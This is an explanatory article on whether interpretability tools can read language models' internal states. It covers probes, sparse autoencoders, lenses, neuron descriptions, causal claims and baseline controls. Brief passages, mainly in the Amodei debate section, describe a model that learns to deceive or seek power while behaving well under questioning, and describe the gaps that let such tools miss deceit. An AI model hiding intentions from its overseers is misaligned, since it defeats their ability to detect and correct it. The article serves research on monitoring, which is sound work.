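# Can interpretability tools read a language model's internal state, and who is qualified to judge?

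## What it means to read a model's internal state

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Developers choose a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions improve. The model's procedures for answering questions emerge during training, and nobody programs them directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of the field's best-known branch as understanding these procedures well enough to predict what a network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

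Early interpretability research studied image models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, dates that period from 2014 to 2020 in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) and recalls single units that responded to cars or to wheels. Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, and by 2026 they were using interpretability tools to examine a new model before its release. Anthropic announced one of these tools as a method for "turning Claude's thoughts into text". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the philosophers Šekrst and Geld (2026) find that description much less careful than the technical paper behind it. Understanding what such a phrase could mean requires knowing what there is inside a model to read.

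### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a list of numbers and keeps one list for every position. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, because each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Part of each layer carries information from earlier positions to later ones. In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the position of "is" can pick up information about "Dallas". Another part works on each position separately.

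At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed table of numbers, called the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). If the model answers correctly, "Austin" gets the top score. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

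An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a large model, each list has thousands of numbers, and even the Dallas prompt produces hundreds of lists because every layer computes one for every token. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one value per token. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept, such as Texas. The pattern is usually a direction, which is a set of fixed proportions among the numbers in the list. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

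Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which works as long as few are active at once. Cammarata recently disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Much of the interpretability toolkit exists because researchers accepted the superposition hypothesis and looked for features spread across many neurons.

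### The tools

The oldest approach is to describe neurons one by one. A person, or now another language model, reads the passages that activate a neuron most and describes what they have in common. This description is a guess about what activates the neuron, and it doesn't cover how the neuron affects the rest of the computation.

To build a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a concept. She then gathers texts with and without it, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.

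Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the language model's activations, using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Šekrst and Geld point out that this training does not reward features for being readable. People or models examine the features afterwards and label them.

Lenses translate an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers. Anthropic's J-lens corrects for those layers by estimating how a small change to the activation would shift the scores of words at this position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. It produces a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The J-lens can only detect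 concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair one model that turns an activation into text with another that rebuilds the activation from that text alone. A close match between the original and rebuilt activations shows that the text carried much of the information.

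Finally, an attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. To draw one, researchers usually build a replacement model, which swaps parts of the original for more readable ones. The graph directly describes this replacement, and it describes the original only as far as the two models agree. On a prompt like the one above, an attribution graph for Claude Haiku 3.5 showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model produced "Austin".

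### A probe with two numbers

The arithmetic behind many of these tools is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a model's activations held only two numbers, and a researcher wanted to know whether they record that a text is in French. She runs the model on texts whose language she knows and fits a probe to the results. The fitting gives her a direction, say (2, −1), and a threshold, say 1. To classify a new text she takes the dot product of its activation with the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up. For a text with the activation (3, 1):

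2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5

Five is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the text as French. An activation of (1, 2) gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, which is below the threshold, so the probe classifies that text as not French. A real probe computes the same kind of sum over thousands of numbers.

If the probe also correctly classifies texts it wasn't fitted on, a text's language can be recovered from the activations. But the model may never use that information. For example, if the later layers use only the second number, changing (3, 1) to (0, 1) lowers the probe's score from 5 to −1 and flips its classification, but leaves the model's output unchanged.

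### Four claims in one phrase

People who say "we can see inside" may mean that some information is present in the activations. They may also mean that the model uses that information, that the information explains what the model did, or that the researchers have missed nothing important. A single experiment rarely supports all four claims.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions helps to sort them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes three levels, often pictured as a ladder. The lowest, association, covers what we can learn by observation alone, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. It is written P(y|x), the probability of y given that we have seen x. The second, intervention, covers what happens if we act, such as whether taking an aspirin will stop a headache. It is written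 P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen. The third, the counterfactual, looks back at a particular case, such as whether the aspirin I took was what stopped my headache.

Evidence from one level is not enough to answer a question from a higher one. In Pearl's example, a shop owner wants to know what would happen if they doubled a price. The sales records may include days when the price was high, but the conditions that made it high may also have changed what customers did. More records of the same sort won't separate the effect of the price from the effect of those conditions.

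Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. That is association, and it supports the first claim, that one can decode refusal from this layer. It doesn't show whether the layer helps produce the refusal. An earlier layer might hold another concept that causes both these activations and the refusal, much as the two-number model carried a record of French that its later layers ignored.

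To support the second claim, a researcher has to intervene in the model, either by copying in an activation from another run (activation patching) or by overwriting a feature, and then watch the output. With the Dallas prompt, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld value this kind of test because it does not depend on the explanation it checks. If the feature had stood for something else, the answer would probably not have changed to the right Californian city. On Joshi and colleagues' reading, the experiment shows only that this intervention changes the output under the tested conditions. Changing other features might also change the behaviour, and the feature the researcher changed may not be what drives the behaviour in ordinary use.

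If the Texas feature *explains* the answer "Austin" in a particular run, the model would have answered differently without that feature. The swap to California doesn't settle whether this is true, because the model may also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, in which case deleting Texas might not change the answer. The swap shows that the feature is sufficient to shift the output, but for the explanation to hold, the feature must be necessary.

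Researchers can test what a language model would have done without a particular activation by running the same prompt through the same weights with that activation removed. They can't do the same for a patient who has taken aspirin, because they can't observe how that same headache would have gone without it. But each test answers the question only for the activation removed. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely out of reach, because someone must specify what stays fixed while the activation changes, and because calling a component *the* mechanism requires ruling out every other route to the same answer.

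Testing one feature, however thoroughly, cannot establish that nothing important has escaped notice, because that claim covers everything the tool did not show and every input the researcher did not try. The limited evidence available suggests that the tools miss a lot. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the error in the autoencoders they examined from the activation itself, so the error was not just noise. Coverage also depends on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining data generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat data did. A model can therefore contain a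 concept that the autoencoder has no feature for. This is a particular problem for safety work, where researchers hope to find that the model shows no sign of deceit.

Published papers do not always keep these claims apart. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of each experiment with the level the claim's wording implied. Readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence, though this does not mean the results were wrong. The study sorted the wording by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", which many researchers use out of habit without meaning anything causal. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to a young field's vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

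### Faithful and plausible

People are also easily satisfied with explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the field's standard terms for judging them. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can be one without being the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones, but nothing ensures that they describe the actual computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation of it. If that explanation is unfaithful, it does harm because it persuades the judge.

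A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. In one thought experiment, a system highlights the words supposedly behind each answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights never show what led the model to its answer.

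Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. Anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. This rule affects who can judge interpretability claims because it applies to specialists too. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which even experts trusted explanations that came with no guarantee. An expert can contribute a test that the explanation might fail. Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom build these tools, concede that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that one can find a plausible description for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the activations.

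Jacovi and Goldberg would have researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kinds of input, instead of demanding perfect faithfulness. Any explanation short enough to use is an approximation, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. Asking about degree is more useful than asking only whether a method is faithful, though in 2020 they had no way to measure it and left the field to develop one.

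### Two kinds of black box

The phrase "black box" causes similar confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean a system whose internals are inaccessible, as a commercial chatbot's are to a customer who sees only the text going in and out. It can also mean a system whose internals are accessible but not understood. The chatbot's developers, for example, can record every number it computes without being able to make sense of those numbers. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, stresses in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the information "isn't hidden", since researchers have complete access to weights and activations. Amodei describes what they find there as "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

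So when a company says its models are no longer black boxes, it matters whether it means that people can inspect the models' internals or that someone understands them. Inspecting them takes the developer's permission. Understanding them requires working out what the numbers do, and full access alone doesn't achieve that. Goodfire still sees this access as a reason for hope, because biologists have made great progress with far poorer measurements and far less freedom to experiment.

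### The hopeful case and the sceptical one

Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of what success would look like. He writes, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown" more than built, and he attributes many of their risks to our resulting ignorance of how they work. A model might learn in training to deceive people or seek power, and its behaviour is poor evidence of whether it has, because a deceptive model would behave well under questioning. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He bets strongly that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal is tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

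He acknowledges that much remains to be found. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had found at most three per cent. He also expects there to be millions of circuits, the chains of features behind particular answers, but its researchers had traced only a small number, mostly by hand.

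Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) published a rebuttal a month later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that the project rests on a mistaken idea of what a model is. They say that large models are complex systems, with countless weak connections among huge numbers of parts, and that scientists don't explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules. A modern model has terabytes of weights, far more than the explanation of perhaps a paragraph that a person can hold in mind. They reason that if such a short summary captured what the model does, engineers could have built a far smaller model. In their view, the summary will leave out the rare and untidy cases, which is where the dangers tend to lie.

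Hendrycks and Hiscott list disappointing results going back to 2015. Pictures of what activates a neuron in an image model were hard to match with any human concept. Researchers studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, took months to find a group of units involved in one task, and the units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on a decade of investment "roughly nonexistent" and would move resources to representation engineering, a top-down method that looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns.

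The two essays agree more than their titles suggest. Representation engineering reads and alters activations, so its advocates already accept that activations contain information and that one can act on it. Their argument from compression is stronger against a complete account of a model than against a scan for a single property, which can work without explaining everything else. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves say that an MRI for AI would be useful, provided nobody expects it to trace thoughts neuron by neuron. They disagree with Amodei about rare cases. A scan meant to certify a model as safe has to catch the rare cases that a short summary leaves out, and Amodei's own figure of three per cent gives the sceptics some support here.

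Both sides have a stake in the debate. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and Hendrycks helped develop the method his essay recommends. Both pieces also predate the J-lens and natural language autoencoders, so they judge interpretability only on its results up to the spring of 2025.

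## Descriptions of single neurons

Neurons are already part of the language model, whereas researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder before they can use it. What they then read is partly a product of that training. Most work on neurons concerns those in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. If short descriptions of these neurons were accurate, researchers could study the model itself without needing a more readable stand-in. Much of the field gave up on this idea around 2023, but several groups took it up again in the autumn of 2026.

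### Writing and testing a description

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual method step by step. The team, from the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They first ran the model on a large collection of chats and web pages and kept, for each neuron, the excerpts on which its activation was highest. They then gave 10 to 20 of these excerpts to another language model, with the most strongly activating words marked, and asked for a description. The descriptions varied a lot in quality, so the team collected 25 per neuron and kept the best.

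Choosing the best one takes a score. A third model, the simulator, receives a description and a new excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. Suppose the actual activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 10, and the simulator predicts 0, 4, 4 and 8. Both lists average 4, so the deviations from the average are (−4, −4, 2, 6) and (−4, 0, 0, 4). Multiplying the matching deviations and adding up gives 40. The squared deviations add up to 72 for the first list and 32 for the second, and the correlation is

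40 / √(72 × 32) = 40 / 48 ≈ 0.83

A perfect prediction would score 1, and a description that doesn't help at all would score about 0.

The test can give a low score to a description that a reader might accept. One neuron's top excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about data sets and an Italian one about black holes. The candidate description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

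The score mostly reflects strong activations, because Choi and colleagues computed it on the 20 new excerpts that activated the neuron most and 5 random ones. They found that neurons that strongly influenced an answer were sometimes active at a lower level, which their descriptions might not cover.

They also compared the machine's descriptions of 100 neurons with those of a human expert, one of the authors. The machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. This comparison favours the machine a little, since it had 25 attempts at each neuron while the expert made about three, and the simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the machine averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34. The machine's bigger advantage is that describing and scoring a neuron cost less than five cents, which is why anyone can now look up a description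 of every neuron in this model.

### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The best-known example of a neuron that is hard to describe comes from an image model, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. No single phrase describes both, and *NeuronScope* (2026) argues more generally that methods that require one description per neuron produce vague generalisations.

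Superposition offered an explanation for such neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it. The network multiplies the features x by a table of weights W to get the shorter list h. It then multiplies back, adds a constant b and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

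h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The smallest interesting case has two features and one number to store them in. Let W be (1, −1) and b be zero. If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0) and h is 1. Multiplying back gives (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), the right answer. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the network correctly recovers (0, 1). If both are present, they cancel, h is 0, and the network recovers neither. How much this matters depends on how often the features coincide. If each occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, they coincide in one out of ten thousand.

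Networks trained on rare features did develop arrangements like this. With five common features and room for two, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. If large models did the same, a neuron could take part in storing many unrelated features, and the excerpts that activate it most would have no common theme. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

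Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, and the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For example, features that don't overlap might still lie at an angle to the neurons, so that each neuron partly represents several of them.

Two results from 2023 discouraged many researchers from studying single neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, roughly 0.3%, had one that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started that project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% on its most generous measure. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer model out of 14 on a rubric. Cammarata reports that the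 median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to describe or that the description is bad. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people, and that more capable models wrote higher-scoring ones. According to Choi and colleagues, the average score in that study was 0.15, far below what they got a year later. They had changed the model under study, the texts and the simulator, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from neurons that were easier to describe and how much from better tools.

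Some older evidence was also more favorable to interpreting single neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for over 100 features in seven language models. Early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, roughly as superposition predicts, but middle layers had some neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature.

### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped introduce the idea of superposition, which he now disputes. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to be a way of storing the car feature for later layers to read, which the field came to call superposition. They showed only one such circuit. Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted it, because no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of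 no second published example.

Cammarata's strongest evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data but added ordinary later improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered coarser categories. One neuron handled many kinds of car, for example, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. On the superposition account, each neuron in a smaller network should instead respond to more unrelated things.

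*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports less favorable results for single neurons in AlexNet, another early image model. The main directions of variation across many neurons gave more complete explanations than the most important single neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, so both results may be right. If so, how engineers build a network affects how readable its neurons are.

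Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to patterns related to the one it already detects, then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone looking only at the finished neuron would see two triggers that appear unrelated. When he retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret, they had also expanded to related patterns.

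I would be wary of the idea when a researcher applies it only to fully trained neurons, because almost any two things can be linked through enough intermediate steps. The idea is better supported when the training record shows the intermediate step, as it does with "diy".

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", because they can have different triggers. In Llama, for example, Choi and colleagues found a neuron with strongly positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

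### How the threshold changes the count

These percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A Titanic neuron activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Each of these neurons has one topic if the auditor sets a high threshold. Lowering the threshold adds related topics, and the auditor must then decide whether the cluster counts as one function. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he was considering strong activations and the samples were small.

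A neuron's description also depends on the tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had assessed context using only the preceding text. Cammarata puts little weight on any single figure, and says he included one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

Weak activations may have their own functions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) links different concepts to different ranges of the same neuron's activation. Intervening on one range changed the target concept and did substantially less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron. A description based on the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly would cover only the highest range.

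### How many neurons a prediction needs

Ignoring weak activations would be easier to justify if the model hardly used them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many separate groups of neurons, and a router picks a few groups for each token. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. That is a small rise for such a large cut, though an average over ordinary text can hide greater damage on particular tasks.

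To determine what counts as one job, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the network drove each neuron's activation and which later parts used it, and grouped similar cases into modes. This sorts activations by what the network does with them, so nobody has to decide first whether two topics are related. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare tornado mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

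Choi and colleagues' descriptions passed several tests. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy contrast, since a random passage is seldom related to the neuron's topic. When Choi and colleagues tried using the descriptions, they found that users also needed to know about related contexts in which a feature is *not* relevant.

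A harder test was to switch a neuron off and measure how much of the damage a simulation based on its description could repair. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, at least at their highest activations.

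All of this holds for the texts that Tigges and colleagues used. The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), but asks how it would fare on gibberish, on malicious prompts, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The critic suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. An explanation of a neuron that is active on mentions of Colorado may well fail this check. The check matters most for safety work, which is concerned with behaviour that the prompt gives little reason to expect.

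The figure of 2.9% also comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) used that rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to stay within it. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up.

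| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This doesn't count against Cammarata's claim, which is about whether each neuron has a describable job. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and still have a good description for every one. But it does make it less likely that a person could follow a whole prediction by reading the neurons. Part of the rise may also come from setting the error budget at 2.9% of the model's loss, since larger models usually have a lower loss and are therefore allowed a smaller absolute error.

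The replication raises two problems with the original measurement. Tigges and colleagues did not include a shared group of neurons that is active on every token. With that group counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and inneratom-ai got nearly the same effect by sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed. A labelling study to test the 90% figure is planned but hasn't appeared.

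### What a neuron adds

An active MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The usual description of a neuron leaves this out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses the J-lens to translate this contribution into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is clearly polysemantic. But the J-lens translates its contribution as "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper. The automated description of the neuron in Transluce's database doesn't mention John.

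Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only contributions that have a one-word name, because the J-lens works only in single tokens. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

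Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to expect something similar. She believes that a well-trained model with no capacity to spare uses something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The stream also needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 458,752 neurons add to a stream that is only 4,096 numbers wide. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that breaks a model's MLP weights into components, which found fewer active components than there are neurons.

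Another reason for features to line up with neurons, which Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022, is that the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately. It doesn't do this to the individual numbers in the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by looking for the smallest set of units that could account for a behaviour. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons than when they came from the MLP's output, after the layer had mixed the neurons together. Earlier comparisons had often used the mixed version, which may be part of why neurons did so badly in them.

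### From a name to an explanation

A description of when a neuron is active can score well but leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI's researchers gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would score equally well in either case.

Names for neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' outputs to the stream steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Transluce's own users, working with an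 interface built on neuron descriptions, found previously unknown spurious correlations behind some of Llama's mistakes. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and had trouble with the number of descriptions. The interface sorts relevant neurons into clusters, but the clusters sometimes weren't informative.

To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know how neurons work together, which may be unclear even when each neuron is readable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still regard neurons as polysemantic, and they argue that interactions would be hard to read even with a perfect set of features. All features pass through the same narrow residual stream, so the weights can show a strong link between two features that are never active together, or a link that doesn't help the model or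 even harms it. Someone reading the weights would mistake such a link for part of the mechanism.

Arora and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the neuron descriptions at Transluce, avoid part of this problem by tracing influence on particular inputs. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then kept only the top-ranked neurons, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured on 40 new pairs how much of the preference survived. Writing m for the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, their measure is

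faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them are fixed at their averages. If the full model's margin is 5, the margin with no neurons is 1 and the circuit's margin is 4.8, the faithfulness is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should destroy the preference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. This was about as few as they needed with features from a sparse autoencoder, and it required no second network.

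They also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers prompts like the Dallas one. Small sets of neurons handled separate steps, such as identifying the city's state, and altering them changed the answer. This is much closer to an explanation than a list of names, because it covers what the neurons do for this particular output.

Arora and colleagues treat the model's attention as fixed when they rank the neurons, so their circuits don't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. Their measure also requires a researcher to specify two competing outputs in advance, such as "have" and "has". Such pairs are easy to find in grammar, but a behaviour like deceiving a user can take many forms, and a researcher would first have to decide which two words to compare.

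## Comparison with simple baselines and untrained networks

A good score for an interpretability tool means little until we know what a worthless tool would score. Researchers find this out with controls, much as doctors compare a drug with a placebo. One control replaces the tool with something trivial, such as a count of the words in the text. If the word count detects a topic equally well, the tool has added nothing to that task. Another control applies the tool to a language model with random weights. This model hasn't been trained, so nothing the tool finds in it can come from training.

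Linear probes need controls because a probe can succeed by memorising. In a control task, the researcher gives every word an arbitrary tag, so that "dog" is always a 3 and "run" always a 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the tags. The language model can't have learned these made-up tags, so any success comes from the probe memorising each word's tag. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and arbitrary tags with 90%. The five-point gap is better evidence about the model than the 95% accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also cites studies from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information with surprisingly high accuracy from randomised representations of text.

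### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of the recent controls concern sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder has two stages. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one value for each feature in the dictionary and zeros for most of them. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

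E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and f is a function such as ReLU that turns many of the values into zeros. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training minimises, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and those in x̂. The second, the sparsity penalty, is a constant, λ, times the sum of the feature values. The autoencoder would switch every feature off if it were trained only on the penalty. If it were trained only on the reconstruction error, it could copy each number through unchanged, without separating anything, because it has more features than the activation has numbers.

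Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using both features, with values 3 and 1, gives a perfect reconstruction and a sum of 4. Using only the first gives (3, 0), with an error of 1 and a sum of 3. The totals depend on λ:

λ = 0.5: both features 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, one feature 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5

λ = 2: both features 0 + 2 × 4 = 8, one feature 1 + 2 × 3 = 7

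Using both features is better with the smaller penalty, but with the larger one it is better to drop the second, and the reconstruction then loses whatever that feature stood for. Many newer autoencoders limit the number of active features directly, but they too give up some accuracy in the reconstruction to use fewer features.

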